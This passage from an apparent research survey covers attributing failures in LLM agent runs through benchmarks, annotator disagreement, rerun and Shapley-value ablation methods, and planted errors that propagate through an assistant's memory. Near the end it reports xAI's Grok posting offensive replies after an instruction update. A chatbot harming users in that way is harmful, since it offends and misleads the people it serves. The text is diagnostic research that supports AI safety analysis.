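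Labels for supporting steps help partly, because a method gets credit for each step it recovers. Chen and colleagues' benchmark still scores these steps one by one and leaves the primary cause out of the scoring. A method can therefore get full marks without showing that two steps had an effect only together, or that either could replace the other. A³Bench divides a joint cause into separate questions, so a method can correctly answer the questions about the policy and the booking number without detecting that the cancellation needed both.

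There is often no single correct source to label. When two reviewers checked the labelled sources in A³Bench, at least one of them flagged 17.6% of the questions, always because another source was also plausible. One question asks why an agent looked up a customer's email address a second time. The labelled source is the failed first lookup, but the message before it, in which the customer gave the wrong address, is also plausible. Without the flagged questions, the small models still scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70.4% to 67.9%, but Sonnet was slightly ahead when all four kinds of question counted equally.

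Experts disagree much more when nobody asks them to settle on one answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of this disagreement may be due to carelessness, but some reflects different views of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first. A benchmark that keeps one label per run would count many of these expert judgments as errors.

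Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a deeper problem that more annotators would not solve. Someone who reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the outcome from something that occurred alongside it. Labelled evidence in question answering has a similar weakness. A better label for a joint cause would list the smallest sets of elements whose removal prevents the action in reruns. For the disclosure, these sets would be the note alone and the file alone.

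### Running the agent again

Several methods rerun the agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if the run now succeeds. Like leave-one-out, this can miss errors when either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, because the run still fails if the agent makes the second mistake after the first is corrected.

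In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the model choose a step again and continue the run from there, and repeats this many times. Choosing an early, irrelevant step again can change the outcome, because the agent also chooses the later, decisive step again. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. For joint causes, the method estimates Shapley values, where $v(S)$ is the probability of failure when the agent keeps the recorded steps in $S$ and chooses the others again.

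In a synthetic test where the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, the Shapley estimates for those steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and the estimate for an irrelevant third step was about 0. The total effect implies that a fresh choice goes wrong 30% of the time. The interaction between the two steps is therefore $1-0.3-0.3+0.09=0.49$, a synergy, which could be computed from the same runs as the Shapley values. Shah has validated the method only on synthetic examples, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

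In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring interactions between an agent's paths of influence. They planted an error in an assistant's reply, which could affect later turns by entering the assistant's memory or by shaping the user's next question. With a language model playing the user, they ran each conversation in all four combinations of the two paths being open or closed to the error, and computed the pairwise difference. It was mostly negative or near zero, perhaps because the paths overlap and a response that already contains the error cannot get much worse.

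A second experiment repaired the conversation three turns after the error. Resetting the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, resetting the memory removed 70.2%, and resetting both removed 98.3%. The separate resets add up to 97.7%, so there was almost no interaction on average, and single scores would have predicted the joint repair well. Individual conversations may still have had interactions that cancelled out in the average. The study also kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory, which favours the memory path.

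A rerun is reliable only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment in 24 situations, restored it, and let a fixed program continue in place of a language model. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator that decided which tool calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. Hosted language models add randomness that an investigator cannot save, so each condition needs several reruns, including a control in which nothing is changed.

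### Incidents and case reports

No published account of a real incident appears to describe joint ablation of a recorded agent run. The nearest case is xAI's investigation of its chatbot Grok, which posted offensive replies on X in July 2025 after an update that was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's statement, reproduced in a July 12 blog post by Simon Willison (Willison, 2025), says that the company ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three lines in the chatbot's instructions, which told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human.

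The statement does not give results for removing each line separately and all three together, so it does not show whether deleting one line would have been enough. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that outsiders have no detailed documentation of how xAI controls the model, so they cannot easily check this.

A case report can show that a certain kind of cause is possible, and reruns with and without the suspected element can show that it mattered in that run. Case reports cannot show how common such causes are, because investigators choose which cases to write up. Qian and colleagues designed seven of their eight cases, which makes the causes easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary use. To estimate how often joint causes matter, investigators would need to sample real incidents at random, rerun them with the suspected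 elements removed separately and together, and include the cases where they found no cause.
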